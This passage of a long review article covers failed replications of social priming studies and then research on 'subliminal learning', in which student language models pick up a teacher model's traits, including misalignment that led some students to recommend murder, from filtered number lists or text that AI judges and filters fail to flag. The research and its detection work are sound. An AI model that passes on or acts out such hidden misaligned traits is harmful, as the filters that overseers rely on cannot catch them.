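Ap Dijksterhuis, who had also worked on the "cola" experiment, volunteered one of his best-known findings for such a test. In 1998 he and Ad van Knippenberg had reported that people who imagined being a professor scored 13 percentage points higher on trivia questions than people who imagined being a football hooligan. Participants spent five minutes writing about their imaginary lives, so the cue wasn't subliminal, but they supposedly didn't realise that it affected their answers.

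O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment using a procedure that Dijksterhuis had helped develop and had approved. The main analysis covered 4,493 people at 23 laboratories. The professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher, about one twenty-fifth of a question on a 30-question test. Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had found in unpublished runs that the effect appeared only in men, but the new data showed no sign of that either.

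Before these results came out, another researcher had examined the distribution of 18 significant results on professor priming and concluded that they contained real evidence. The large repeat experiment shows how misleading such a check can be when all the data come from published successes.

In 1979, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer reported that reading visible hostile words made people judge an ambiguous character as more hostile. *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) describes a repeat of the experiment by many laboratories that found no effect large enough to detect routinely.

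Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close repeats of 49 social priming findings. When the team repeating a study included one of the original authors, 12 of 18 repeats succeeded, and the average effect was 0.40. When the team was independent, none of 52 succeeded, and the average effect was 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.03.

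The typical independent repeat had about 126 people. With samples of that size, roughly half of the repeats should have succeeded if the effects were real and about as large as the meta-analyses suggest. If none of the effects existed, one or two repeats would be expected to succeed by chance.

Original authors might succeed more often because they understand the method better. They also have more to lose from a failure and may make more favourable choices in the analysis. Only one of the 27 preregistered repeats succeeded, which makes favourable analysis the more likely explanation, although few of the original authors' repeats can have been preregistered.

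### The hidden-moderator defence

A moderator is a condition that changes the size of an effect, as thirst supposedly did in the Lipton experiments. Defenders of priming reasonably argue that failed repeats may have missed an unidentified moderator. For example, the word "hooligan" means little to people who have never heard of football hooligans, so O'Donnell and colleagues gave participants a description. Weingarten and colleagues quote Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, who argue that a repeat can copy an experiment's materials exactly and still fail to create the same psychological situation.

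Dai and colleagues add that researchers who repeat studies also make choices that can produce a false failure, and that journals may now prefer to publish failures. Sherman and Rivers (2021) accept in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks* that social priming research had problems, but object that researchers had cherry-picked the studies they repeated. This objection limits what the 52 failures can show about the thousands of priming experiments nobody has repeated, but it doesn't restore confidence in the 49 findings that researchers did repeat.

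If hidden moderators make an effect appear in some settings and not in others, the results of repeat experiments should vary more than they would by chance alone. Mac Giolla and colleagues found almost no such extra variation among the 52 independent repeats. The hidden-moderator defence therefore requires the necessary condition to have been absent, or nearly so, in all of them.

As with the conditions proposed for brand priming, supporters of this defence have to name the missing condition in advance and say how to measure it without looking at the outcome. Someone then has to run the experiment with and without that condition and compare the effects. Researchers need about 256 people to detect a priming effect of 0.35, but about 1,024 to show that it occurs under one condition and disappears under the other. An independent laboratory should do the work, and everyone should agree in advance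 what result would count against the theory.

Weingarten and colleagues found stronger priming when people valued the goal or outcome, and suggested that participants in failed repeat experiments might have cared less about it. Dai and colleagues' larger dataset supports only part of this idea. Priming was weaker when researchers made a goal less valuable, but making it more valuable did not strengthen the effect.

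The defence becomes an excuse if its supporters choose a new condition after each failure and never test any of them. It would also undermine the original claims, because if nobody can say when a cue works, the first success gives no reason to expect another, and an advertiser could not use the cue.

### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

There is good evidence that hidden words affect how people recognise other words, but only very briefly. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing* notes that in masked experiments on emotional words and pictures, the target usually follows the start of the prime within a tenth of a second, and the effects seem to disappear at longer intervals.

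Whether priming has a small effect on an immediate choice is contested. Trappey's data are consistent with a small effect, as are some of the later experiments on thirsty people, but the Würzburg repeat of the Lipton experiment found no effect even in its most favourable condition. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.12 would take more than 2,000 people, several times as many as any of the drink experiments had. Until someone runs a preregistered test that large, a small effect remains possible.

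The claim that hidden messages can persuade a mass audience is unsupported. Trappey's meta-analysis contains no field tests, and broader meta-analyses mostly cover laboratory studies of visible cues. The encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal* reports that nobody had replicated any claimed subliminal effect, even in a setting that resembled advertising.

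## Training experiments: traits passed between AI models in unrelated data

Researchers from Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), the Berkeley group Truthful AI and several universities announced subliminal learning in July 2025. The peer-reviewed account is Cloud, Le and colleagues' *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). The team put its training data and code in a public repository, so anyone can check the numbers for references to owls.

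### The owl experiment

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and followed the steps that van der Weijden and colleagues later repeated. The teacher continued short number sequences 30,000 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted answers, which made up between 23 and 38 per cent of the total depending on the teacher, and kept a random 10,000 of the rest. These lists contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation.

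The researchers trained the student on the whole set ten times. They then asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and collected 200 answers to each. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named owls 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other animals and five trees, and all ten students named their teacher's choice more often than before.

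The researchers had picked these animals and trees partly on the basis of preliminary runs, which could have favoured the ones that worked. To check, they chose 15 animals by a fixed rule before seeing any results, and found a similar effect. When they had the student models write stories or answer multiple-choice questions instead, the shift was weaker and a few models didn't show it.

It is less clear that the student acquired a preference. A reader who repeated the experiment reported, in the comments on the forum version of Cloud, Le and colleagues' announcement, *Subliminal Learning*, that the owl student also named owls more often when asked for its *least* favourite animal. It did so only about 1 per cent of the time, but the original model practically never did. Training may have made the model more likely to say "owl" in general, as well as making it favour owls.

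### Misaligned teachers, code and written reasoning

A preference for owls is harmless, so the team also tested misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against human values or interests. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code can make it misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. Cloud and colleagues used this method to make a misaligned teacher from the larger GPT-4.1. They also made two control teachers from the same model, one fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for educational purposes. Neither control became misaligned.

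All three teachers wrote number lists. The researchers removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, or 187, the California penal code's number for murder. They then asked the students eight neutral questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, 200 times each. Another language model scored the answers for misalignment.

The researchers ran a similar test with written reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer. The teacher models solved primary-school maths problems, and the researchers removed every solution that had a wrong answer or that an AI judge flagged as misaligned.

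| What GPT-4.1 was trained on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0% |
| Numbers from the control teachers | under 1% |
| Numbers from the misaligned teacher | almost 10% |
| Reasoning from the control teachers | under 1% |
| Reasoning from the misaligned teacher | about 8% |

Some of the answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity. Students of the misaligned teacher also made more false statements on a standard test of truthfulness, though the rise was only 2 per cent for students trained on numbers.

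These rates depend on how the researchers worded their questions. For students trained on numbers, they ended each question with a request for about nine more words, one per line, to make it resemble the number task. They found that this increased the effect, so the 10 per cent figure probably overstates how often such a student would misbehave in an ordinary conversation. But the control students got the same questions, so the wording can't explain the gap between the two groups.

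In the code experiment, teachers that favoured an animal or tree completed short Python programs. The researchers removed programs containing the favourite's name, between 2.5 and 5.4 per cent of the total. They then used GPT-4.1 to look for subtler references and removed less than 1 per cent more. Every student still moved towards its teacher's favourite, compared with students trained on code from a teacher with no assigned favourite.

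### What the controls rule out

The control student, trained on number lists from GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt, showed no comparable shift, so training on number lists is not enough to cause it. The effect also depends on which animal the teacher preferred. A student of the eagle teacher, for example, was no more likely than before to name owls, and students often named a target animal less than before when their teacher preferred a different one.

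The researchers shuffled the numbers within lists and between lists, which tests whether the student simply associated owls with numbers the owl teacher used more often. Shuffling keeps every number but destroys the order, and it made the effect much weaker. Most of the signal must therefore depend on where the numbers appear, though their frequencies may contribute a little.

Another possibility is that the lists contain a clue that GPT-4.1 nano can detect when it reads them. The researchers put the training examples into the model's prompt instead of training on them, in one case the entire set of thousands, and then asked for its favourite animal. It named animals at the usual rates. A specially chosen number in a prompt can apparently have an effect, though. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* describes finding a number linked to owls inside a model, 087, and inducing a preference for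 owls by putting that number in the prompt.

The most informative control used students built on a different model from the teacher's. If the numbers meant "owl", any capable model should be able to learn from them. The team tried every pairing of four OpenAI models, and also paired GPT-4.1 nano with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They used only animals that both models in a pair could pass to copies of themselves, so that a failure could not be blamed on one model's insensitivity to that animal. Traits did not reliably pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. An OpenAI developer had said in an interview that those two share a starting point, so the exception supports the explanation that transfer depends on a shared starting point.

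A forum reader suggested that the failures might instead come from differences in how the models split text into chunks called tokens. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, whereas the OpenAI models can treat a three-digit number as one token. One of the researchers replied that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano all split text the same way and still did not pass traits to one another.

This control covered only number lists from teacher models that favoured particular animals, so it can't rule out leftover meaning in the maths reasoning, where ordinary language offers many more ways to express an attitude. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a later forum post, reports with some caveats that favourable attitudes towards subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan passed between different model families through normal-looking text. The case that the signal has no meaning is therefore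 stronger for numbers than for written reasoning, which is closer to what companies train on.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a shared starting point makes some transfer almost unavoidable under idealised conditions. Put all of a model's weights into one long list, θ. The teacher and student both start at θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_T$$

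Here Δ<sub>T</sub> is the direction of the change and ε is its size. The step reduces the teacher's loss, a score for how far a model is from what its trainers want. For an owl-loving teacher, a low loss would mean a strong tendency to answer "owl". The student then takes one step, in direction Δ<sub>S</sub>, towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. If ε is small enough,

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \ge 0$$

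This product is positive when the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and zero when they are at right angles. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change. When the product is positive, the student's loss on the teacher's original task also falls, even if the student has seen nothing related to that task.

The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let *J*(*x*) be a table showing how much each output on input *x* responds to each weight. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about ε*J*(*x*)Δ<sub>T</sub>. The student changes each weight in proportion to how much that weight would help close this gap, so

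$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx 2\varepsilon \times \text{average of } \lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2$$

A square can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's training had no first-order effect on its answers to those inputs. In a language model, many weights help produce both number lists and answers about animals. Changing them to favour owls slightly alters the numbers, and a student that learns to reproduce the altered numbers changes some of those weights in the same direction.

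If the teacher and student start from different weights, that difference causes most of the gap between their outputs. The student's training step then mostly corrects for the different starting weights, and the teacher's new trait has very little influence on it. The theorem is therefore consistent with the failure of traits to pass between unrelated models.

The actual experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions in almost every other way.

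| The theorem assumes | The main owl experiment |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student start from the same weights | They did |
| Training changed the teacher's weights | A system prompt changed its behaviour, and its weights stayed the same |
| The student takes one small step | The student went through 10,000 examples ten times |
| The student copies the teacher's full set of probabilities | The student saw only the numbers the teacher happened to produce |
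| Nobody filters the outputs | The filter removed 23 to 38 per cent |

The researchers repeated the owl experiment with fine-tuned teachers and saw the effect again, which addresses the second row of the table but not the others. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the transfer, so it would hold even if the share of "owl" answers rose only from 12 per cent to 12.001. When a forum reader raised this point, one of the researchers agreed that "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results". The theorem makes the finding less mysterious, but the evidence for a large effect comes only from the experiments.

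### Recognising digits without seeing any

The team also demonstrated the effect in a much simpler network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher network to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs changed too, because they depend on the same inner layers.

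They then trained a copy of the original untrained network, the student, to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could recognise digits afterwards, even though its training included no digit images or labels. Its digit outputs still had their random starting weights, but the teacher had started with the same weights and had learned inner layers that worked with them. The student's inner layers had become similar enough to the teacher's for the student's digit outputs to be useful.

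*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of this experiment with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. Cloud and colleagues found that with more extra outputs, students became almost as accurate as the teacher.

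When the student started from different random weights, the effect disappeared. It partly returned if the researchers first trained that student to imitate the teacher's original outputs, and in one set of tests accuracy levelled off at around 37 per cent. The effect may therefore not require the same starting weights if one model has already learned to imitate the other closely. This could matter in practice because AI companies often train one model to imitate another.

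Kitkana and Arora also used the digit network to study what happens when a student takes many steps. They measured the angle between each imitation step and the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But 78 per cent of the roughly 300 steps a student takes pointed slightly towards better digit recognition.

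They then removed the helpful part of each step. The students still learned to match the extra outputs, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. This drop is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had removed whatever would have improved digit recognition most directly. But it does show that, in this network, nearly all of the transfer comes from many tiny nudges of the kind the theorem describes. The same may not be true of language models, which are vastly larger.

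### What does "hidden" mean here?

The lists must contain the signal. If an owl teacher's numbers followed exactly the same pattern as a neutral teacher's, students trained on them could differ only by chance. Calling the signal "hidden" therefore means that particular people or tools failed to find it.

Cloud and colleagues read the most common outputs, asked a language model to judge the data, and prompted the original model to identify the trait behind a set of examples. The original model did no better than chance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a study of the mechanism, used an AI judge to screen out even remote associations with cats, such as 9 for nine lives or 24 for whiskers.

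Like the forced-choice tests in masked priming, these checks can miss a signal if they are weak. Cloud and colleagues report that their AI judge could barely tell a misaligned teacher's maths solutions from an aligned one's. Either the solutions contained almost no visible sign of misalignment, or the judge was poor at spotting it. The full filter, which also checked the answers, removed 56 per cent of the misaligned teacher's solutions and only 12 and 23 per cent of the control teachers'. The unfiltered output was therefore visibly different, and only differences that remained after filtering can count as hidden.

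The paper includes ten of the solutions that only just passed the filter, and they look innocent, though one, for a question about a bakery, contains "smith_pies", which looks like a variable name from a computer program. That may be a trace of the teacher's training on code, but the control teachers had also trained on code, so it wouldn't explain why only one group of students became misaligned.

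Statistical tools do little better with numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues' classifier performed near chance on the trait and control lists, which both had too many numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports no trace of the animal in the original model's internal activity as it processed the lists. The researchers also calculated gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model. These partly revealed the animal when a steering vector had created the teacher's preference, but not when a system prompt had. Even then, the method needed a list of candidate animals to check against.

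*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, by Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), describes an attempt to trace the trait to individual training examples. The researchers estimated how much each token in the lists contributed to a student's tendency to name a certain animal. In one Qwen model, training on the highest-ranked tenth of the tokens increased the tendency to name dogs as much as training on all of them did. The ranking worked much less well for elephants, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. To use this method, an inspector would also have to know which animal to look for.

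The trait is easier to find after training. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the same model on several different kinds of data from one teacher and compared how the weights changed. The changes needed for each task varied, while the change caused by the teacher's trait stayed much the same. Their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance. For example, a skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 would score 1.25, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100.

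They then exaggerated the highest-scoring direction in the model, which made it mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method works without anyone specifying the trait in advance, but it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. A person also has to judge the result, because the method produces a direction even when there is no trait to find.

These successes all concern animals, which a model can name in its output. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits tied to a particular word were undetectable before training but recoverable afterwards. It also reports that no check on the finished model detected a broader behaviour with no single word attached. If that holds generally, misalignment, the trait developers most need to find, will be harder to detect than a preference for owls.

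### How far the results reach

A rise of almost 50 percentage points is very large compared with the effects in the priming experiments, but GPT-4.1 nano's results were unusually consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found large effects for a few animals, including cats, penguins and phoenixes, and weak or negative effects for most others. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, students named the target animal 31 per cent more often on average, relative to their starting rate, while those trained on ordinary numbers named it 8 per cent less often. The team doesn't know why the effect fails for some animals. Adding a few numbers before the question made Qwen's results more consistent, which also suggests that the effect is strongest when the test resembles the training.

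On the forum, one of the researchers said they had been unable to pass on "wealth seeking behavior", and guessed that a long password wouldn't transfer either. The researcher also said that a student trained on owl numbers might come to like other birds more. The effect may therefore strengthen tendencies a model already has more readily than it adds precise new information.

The main error bars come from five training runs on the same set of lists, so they don't include variation from generating the lists. That variation may be large. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which disputes how general the effect is, reports that in other models, changing the random seed when the teacher wrote its data mattered much more than changing it when the student trained. Cloud and colleagues checked their result with newly generated lists, and it held up. They also warn against treating each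 animal or tree as a separately proven case, because they tested many at once.

The researchers acknowledge in *Nature* that their coding and maths prompts are simple and don't reflect how companies use the most advanced models. They leave open which complex traits can transfer, under what conditions, and whether further training on harmless data would undo the change. They also say the mechanism needs more study, according to Nature Asia.

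### Is "subliminal" the right word?

A hidden advertisement contains a message that people could read if it stayed on the screen longer. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* calls the term "subliminal learning" somewhat misleading, because psychologists use "subliminal" for stimuli that would make sense to someone who consciously perceived them. People would find no reference to owls in the owl teacher's numbers, no matter how long they studied them.

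There is also no threshold of perception, since the student receives every number in full. In *Out-of-context and out-of-scope*, Zühlke, Kudenko and Nejdl (2026) compare hidden training data with Vicary's flashes and the Lipton experiments, but point out that language models have no concept of consciousness. They hid 200 short descriptions of a behaviour among 50,000 training examples, and models picked up the behaviour. These descriptions are closer to a flashed word than the numbers are, because anyone who opened the right example could read them.

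The researchers have used the term "subliminal learning" in two ways. In *Nature*, learning counts as subliminal only if the training data have no meaningful connection with the trait. On the forum, one of them said it could also happen in text that mentions owls, as long as the effect came from statistical patterns specific to the model and not from the word "owl". This second definition depends on the proposed cause of the effect. Other people can check training data against the *Nature* definition, but only as well as their filters can detect a connection with the trait.

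The researchers' language about the models has also become more careful. Cloud, Le and colleagues' July 2025 announcement, *Subliminal Learning*, described a teacher that "loves owls". The *Nature* paper mostly describes models that give owl-favouring responses, which doesn't imply that they feel anything. It also refers to "hidden signals in data" and no longer has "subliminal learning" in its title, though the text still uses that term.

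## Repeat experiments on AI models: when the effect appears and when it does not

Experiments on language models need no volunteers, so other researchers could check the owl result quickly. Within sixteen months of the July 2025 announcement, several independent teams had trained their own student models on filtered numbers and found that traits can pass this way. The teams disagree about how often this happens and which training methods allow it.

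### The Zurich repeat

In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues at the University of Zurich repeated the animal experiment on two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. They could not use GPT-4.1 nano because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for it. The effect appeared in both models. In Qwen, the increases in how often students named eagles, pandas and phoenixes were slightly larger than those Cloud and colleagues had found. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

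The team then tried actors and politicians as favourites, replaced the numbers with chess moves, and added a third model, Ministral 8B. In the most dramatic result, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. Overall, preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and chess moves worked less well than numbers. Ministral showed almost no effect with any kind of trait or either kind of data.

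The reversed animals may partly reflect a problem with the test, because a student that has stopped naming animals will also name the teacher's animal less often. Qwen gave a proper answer to the favourite-animal question about 99 per cent of the time before training, and so did the control student, but the students of animal-loving teachers did so only about half the time. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of its own Qwen students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

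Chance may also have affected the results, because the Zurich team, like Cloud and colleagues, trained all five students for each trait on the same lists.

Ministral failed with every trait, which the training settings might explain better than an unlucky set of lists. The team trained all three models at the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Feng and colleagues later found that some preferences pass only within a narrow range of learning rates. This explanation resembles the hidden-moderator defence of priming, but it names a specific condition that anyone can test by training Ministral at other rates.

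The Zurich team expected shorter numbers to carry less information and so weaken the effect, but in Qwen the effect grew stronger as they went from three digits to two and then one. They suggest that shorter numbers concentrate the signal in fewer tokens. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Qwen's tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits and so uses the same ten tokens in every case.

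### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

In June 2026 Todd Nief and colleagues at the University of Chicago published the most direct challenge to the original claim. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, the low-compute form of fine-tuning that most of these experiments use.

A language model contains many large tables of weights. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a table *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

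$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in *B*, which is also the number of rows in *A*. If *W* is a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 57,344 at rank 8 and 7,168 at rank 1.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at many ranks and found that the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

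The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in the test as in training. Students trained at rank 32 under Qwen's standard prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen, named wolves in 50 per cent of their answers when tested with that prompt. With no system prompt they did so in 13 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 9 per cent. Students trained at rank 8 under a prompt saying "You are ChatGPT" named wolves 98 per cent of the time under that prompt and less than 1 per cent of the time under Qwen's.

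The Zurich team used LoRA at rank 8 throughout, so its repeat does not test the LoRA claim. Cloud and colleagues also used rank 8 for their open-weight models, but their strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI has not disclosed how that service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether those results depended on LoRA.

The most thorough reply came in November. Feng and colleagues reproduced the effect's rise and fall across ranks when they trained every rank at the same learning rate. The effect had been weak at low ranks because they need a higher learning rate and had barely trained at the shared one. When the team tuned the rate separately for each rank, the rise disappeared, and the effect weakened from rank 1 to rank 256.

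Full fine-tuning could pass on a preference too, if the student had enough different lists to learn from.

| Training method | Teacher's animal | Number lists | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | Cat | 10,000 | 62% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | Cat | 10,000 | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | Cat | 10,000 | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Cat | 25,800 | 87% |
| Full fine-tuning | Cat | 25,800 | 3% |
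| LoRA, rank 256 | Owl | 250,000 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | Owl | 1,000,000 | 86% |

Students trained with the penalty in the third row still came to favour cats, even though the penalty discourages large changes to the model and is a standard precaution that might be expected to keep out unwanted traits. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights and few lists can memorise the lists, while a restricted student has to find a simpler way to fit them, such as favouring cats. This would explain why showing high-rank students the same 10,000 lists forty times had less effect than showing them 25,800 different lists twice. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody has an independent measure of how simple a preference is for a given model.

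Their percentages are also close to a best case, because for each rank they picked the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would be more likely to pick the learning rate that makes the student best at predicting new number lists, its actual task. When the team chose learning rates that way, cat and dolphin preferences still passed to the student at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences hardly passed at any rank. Many of their comparisons also rely on a single training run.

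Studies also disagreed about the optimiser, the rule that turns a student's errors into changes in its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Camila Blank and colleagues, reports that the effect needs an optimiser that adjusts its step size separately for each weight. Nief and colleagues produced the effect with a plain optimiser. Feng and colleagues found that the plain optimiser worked with 100,000 different lists but failed with 10,000 lists repeated thirty times. Again, the apparent requirement depended on the amount of data.

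### What would make it an artefact?

The students give different answers from the controls, and several teams have measured the difference. Subliminal learning is therefore not an artefact in the sense of something the measurement creates, like the fast walking that appeared only on the stopwatches in Brussels.

Nief and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, for a real effect that a particular training method produces. The million-list experiment shows that LoRA isn't necessary, so the title of their paper is wrong as a general claim. Their claim that the effect is fragile is much better supported. The rank, the learning rate, the number of lists and the system prompt can each determine whether a preference passes at all.

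A fragile effect can still matter if its conditions are common. Nief and colleagues point out that customer fine-tuning services often use LoRA. A company may also train and deploy a model under the same standard system prompt, which would meet the matching condition without anyone intending it.

### How can numbers carry a preference?

The earliest proposed mechanism was token entanglement. A language model computes the probabilities of all possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it can't raise the probability of one token without also raising some others. Amir Zur and colleagues at Bau Lab used this to explain the link they found between "owl" and "087". On this account, a teacher model that favours owls writes 087 slightly more often than usual, and a student model that learns to do the same becomes more likely to say "owl".

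This can explain at most part of the effect. Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens with no such link to the animal, and the students still acquired the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several proposed signals with the preferences that students acquired, using four families of 30 traits, such as colours and cities, and three training set-ups. Measures of entanglement correlated with the results at between −0.13 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

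Schrodi and colleagues instead proposed an explanation based on divergence tokens, the few points in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next digits. Suppose that after "412, 5", a teacher that favours owls would most likely write a 3, and one that favours cats a 7. That digit is then evidence of which teacher the student is copying. According to Nief and colleagues' summary of this work, leaving such digits out of the training removed the effect.

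Divergence tokens locate the signal, but they don't explain why learning to write a 3 should change an answer about animals. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. They compared a model's internal activity, *h*, with and without the instruction to love an animal, and averaged the difference over many prompts:

$$v = \text{average of } \big[h(\text{with the instruction}) - h(\text{with a neutral one})\big]$$

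This is a steering vector. Adding *v* to the activity of an ordinary model makes it behave roughly as if it had received the instruction. The same shift slightly alters the numbers the model writes. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals.

The team tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed *v* from the teacher but kept the instruction, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added *v*, the numbers did pass it on. In the student, undoing the shift along the corresponding direction removed more than half of the effect. A good deal of the effect remained, and the researchers don't claim that steering vectors account for all of it.

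Their account also predicts that students won't learn a preference for an animal if steering, which means adding *v* to an ordinary model, doesn't make that model name the animal. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the success of steering and of subliminal learning correlated fairly well (0.75), and both failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. But Feng and colleagues later transmitted preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model, using rank 1 and higher learning rates. Either steering predicts subliminal learning less well than it seemed to, or stronger steering would have worked for those animals too.

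Blank's team, like Nief's, found no effect under full fine-tuning, but drew a different conclusion. They treat low rank as part of the mechanism, because a steering vector is a single direction in the model's internal activity and a low-rank addition can easily make that kind of change. The later experiments support a modified version of this view. The changes in Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned owl student were spread over nearly 2,000 directions, so the overall change need not be low-rank. Yet when Feng's team kept only the eight strongest directions in each table and scaled them up to the size of the full change, the student named owls just as often.

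The account also fits the finding that the system prompt matters. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect remained. Applying them everywhere except at that word nearly eliminated it. The student seems to have learned to make the shift when it processes that word.

Students do not always acquire exactly the teacher's preference. Zhao and Zhong found that training on data from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 678 of their 900 comparisons, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. They measured gains relative to the starting probability, which can make a small change in a rare answer look large, but the pattern remained when they used final probabilities. A test that counts only the word "emerald" could therefore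 miss much of what the student learned.

### Ordinary sentences and different models

Number lists are convenient for experiments, but companies mostly train models on text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a preference could pass through paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it faithfully paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. An AI judge removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning.

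| Teacher's animal | Rise over control student, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The two large rises are convincing. The small ones are less convincing because the researchers calculated significance from the variation between 50 test questions. That calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which could easily produce a difference of two or three points.

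The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies. The student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than a control student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults. A second AI judge and a manual check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in only about 0.3 per cent of the accepted sentences. The student's answers were apparently affected more by the teacher's wording than by what the sentences said about dolphins.

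Evidence for transfer between different models is weaker, and depends on what counts as subliminal. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, favourable attitudes, such as towards Catholicism, passed from Google's Gemma 3 12B to students from the Qwen and OLMo families through filtered text. One commenter on the forum post preferred to call this "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for effects that don't cross between models.

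The objection has some support. Feng and colleagues examined the Catholicism data from the same group's later version of the experiment and found that about one example in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer AI judge rejected about half of a sample of those examples, but only 2 per cent of the others. When they generated new data and filtered it with that judge, students trained at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from meaning that the original filter missed.

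Number lists leave less room for such leaks, and training on them produces little transfer between different models. Feng and colleagues trained one of Meta's Llama models on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same lists named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of theirs. A shared starting model makes a very large difference but may not be strictly necessary.

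### Skills and conditional behaviour

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026), by part of the original group, reports tests of traits more complex than a favourite animal. The researchers first trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of unusual words. They then collected its answers to unrelated instructions and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student model trained on the remaining answers improved from 27 to 44 per cent correct at counting letters, and to 60 per cent in a version that restricted which parts of both models could change. A control student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 27 per cent.

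The original model could already count letters, though badly, so the training may only have brought out an existing skill. To test a new skill, the researchers invented an arbitrary function that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher learned to account for 92 per cent of the variation in the function's outputs. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher accounted for 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the best straight-line formula.

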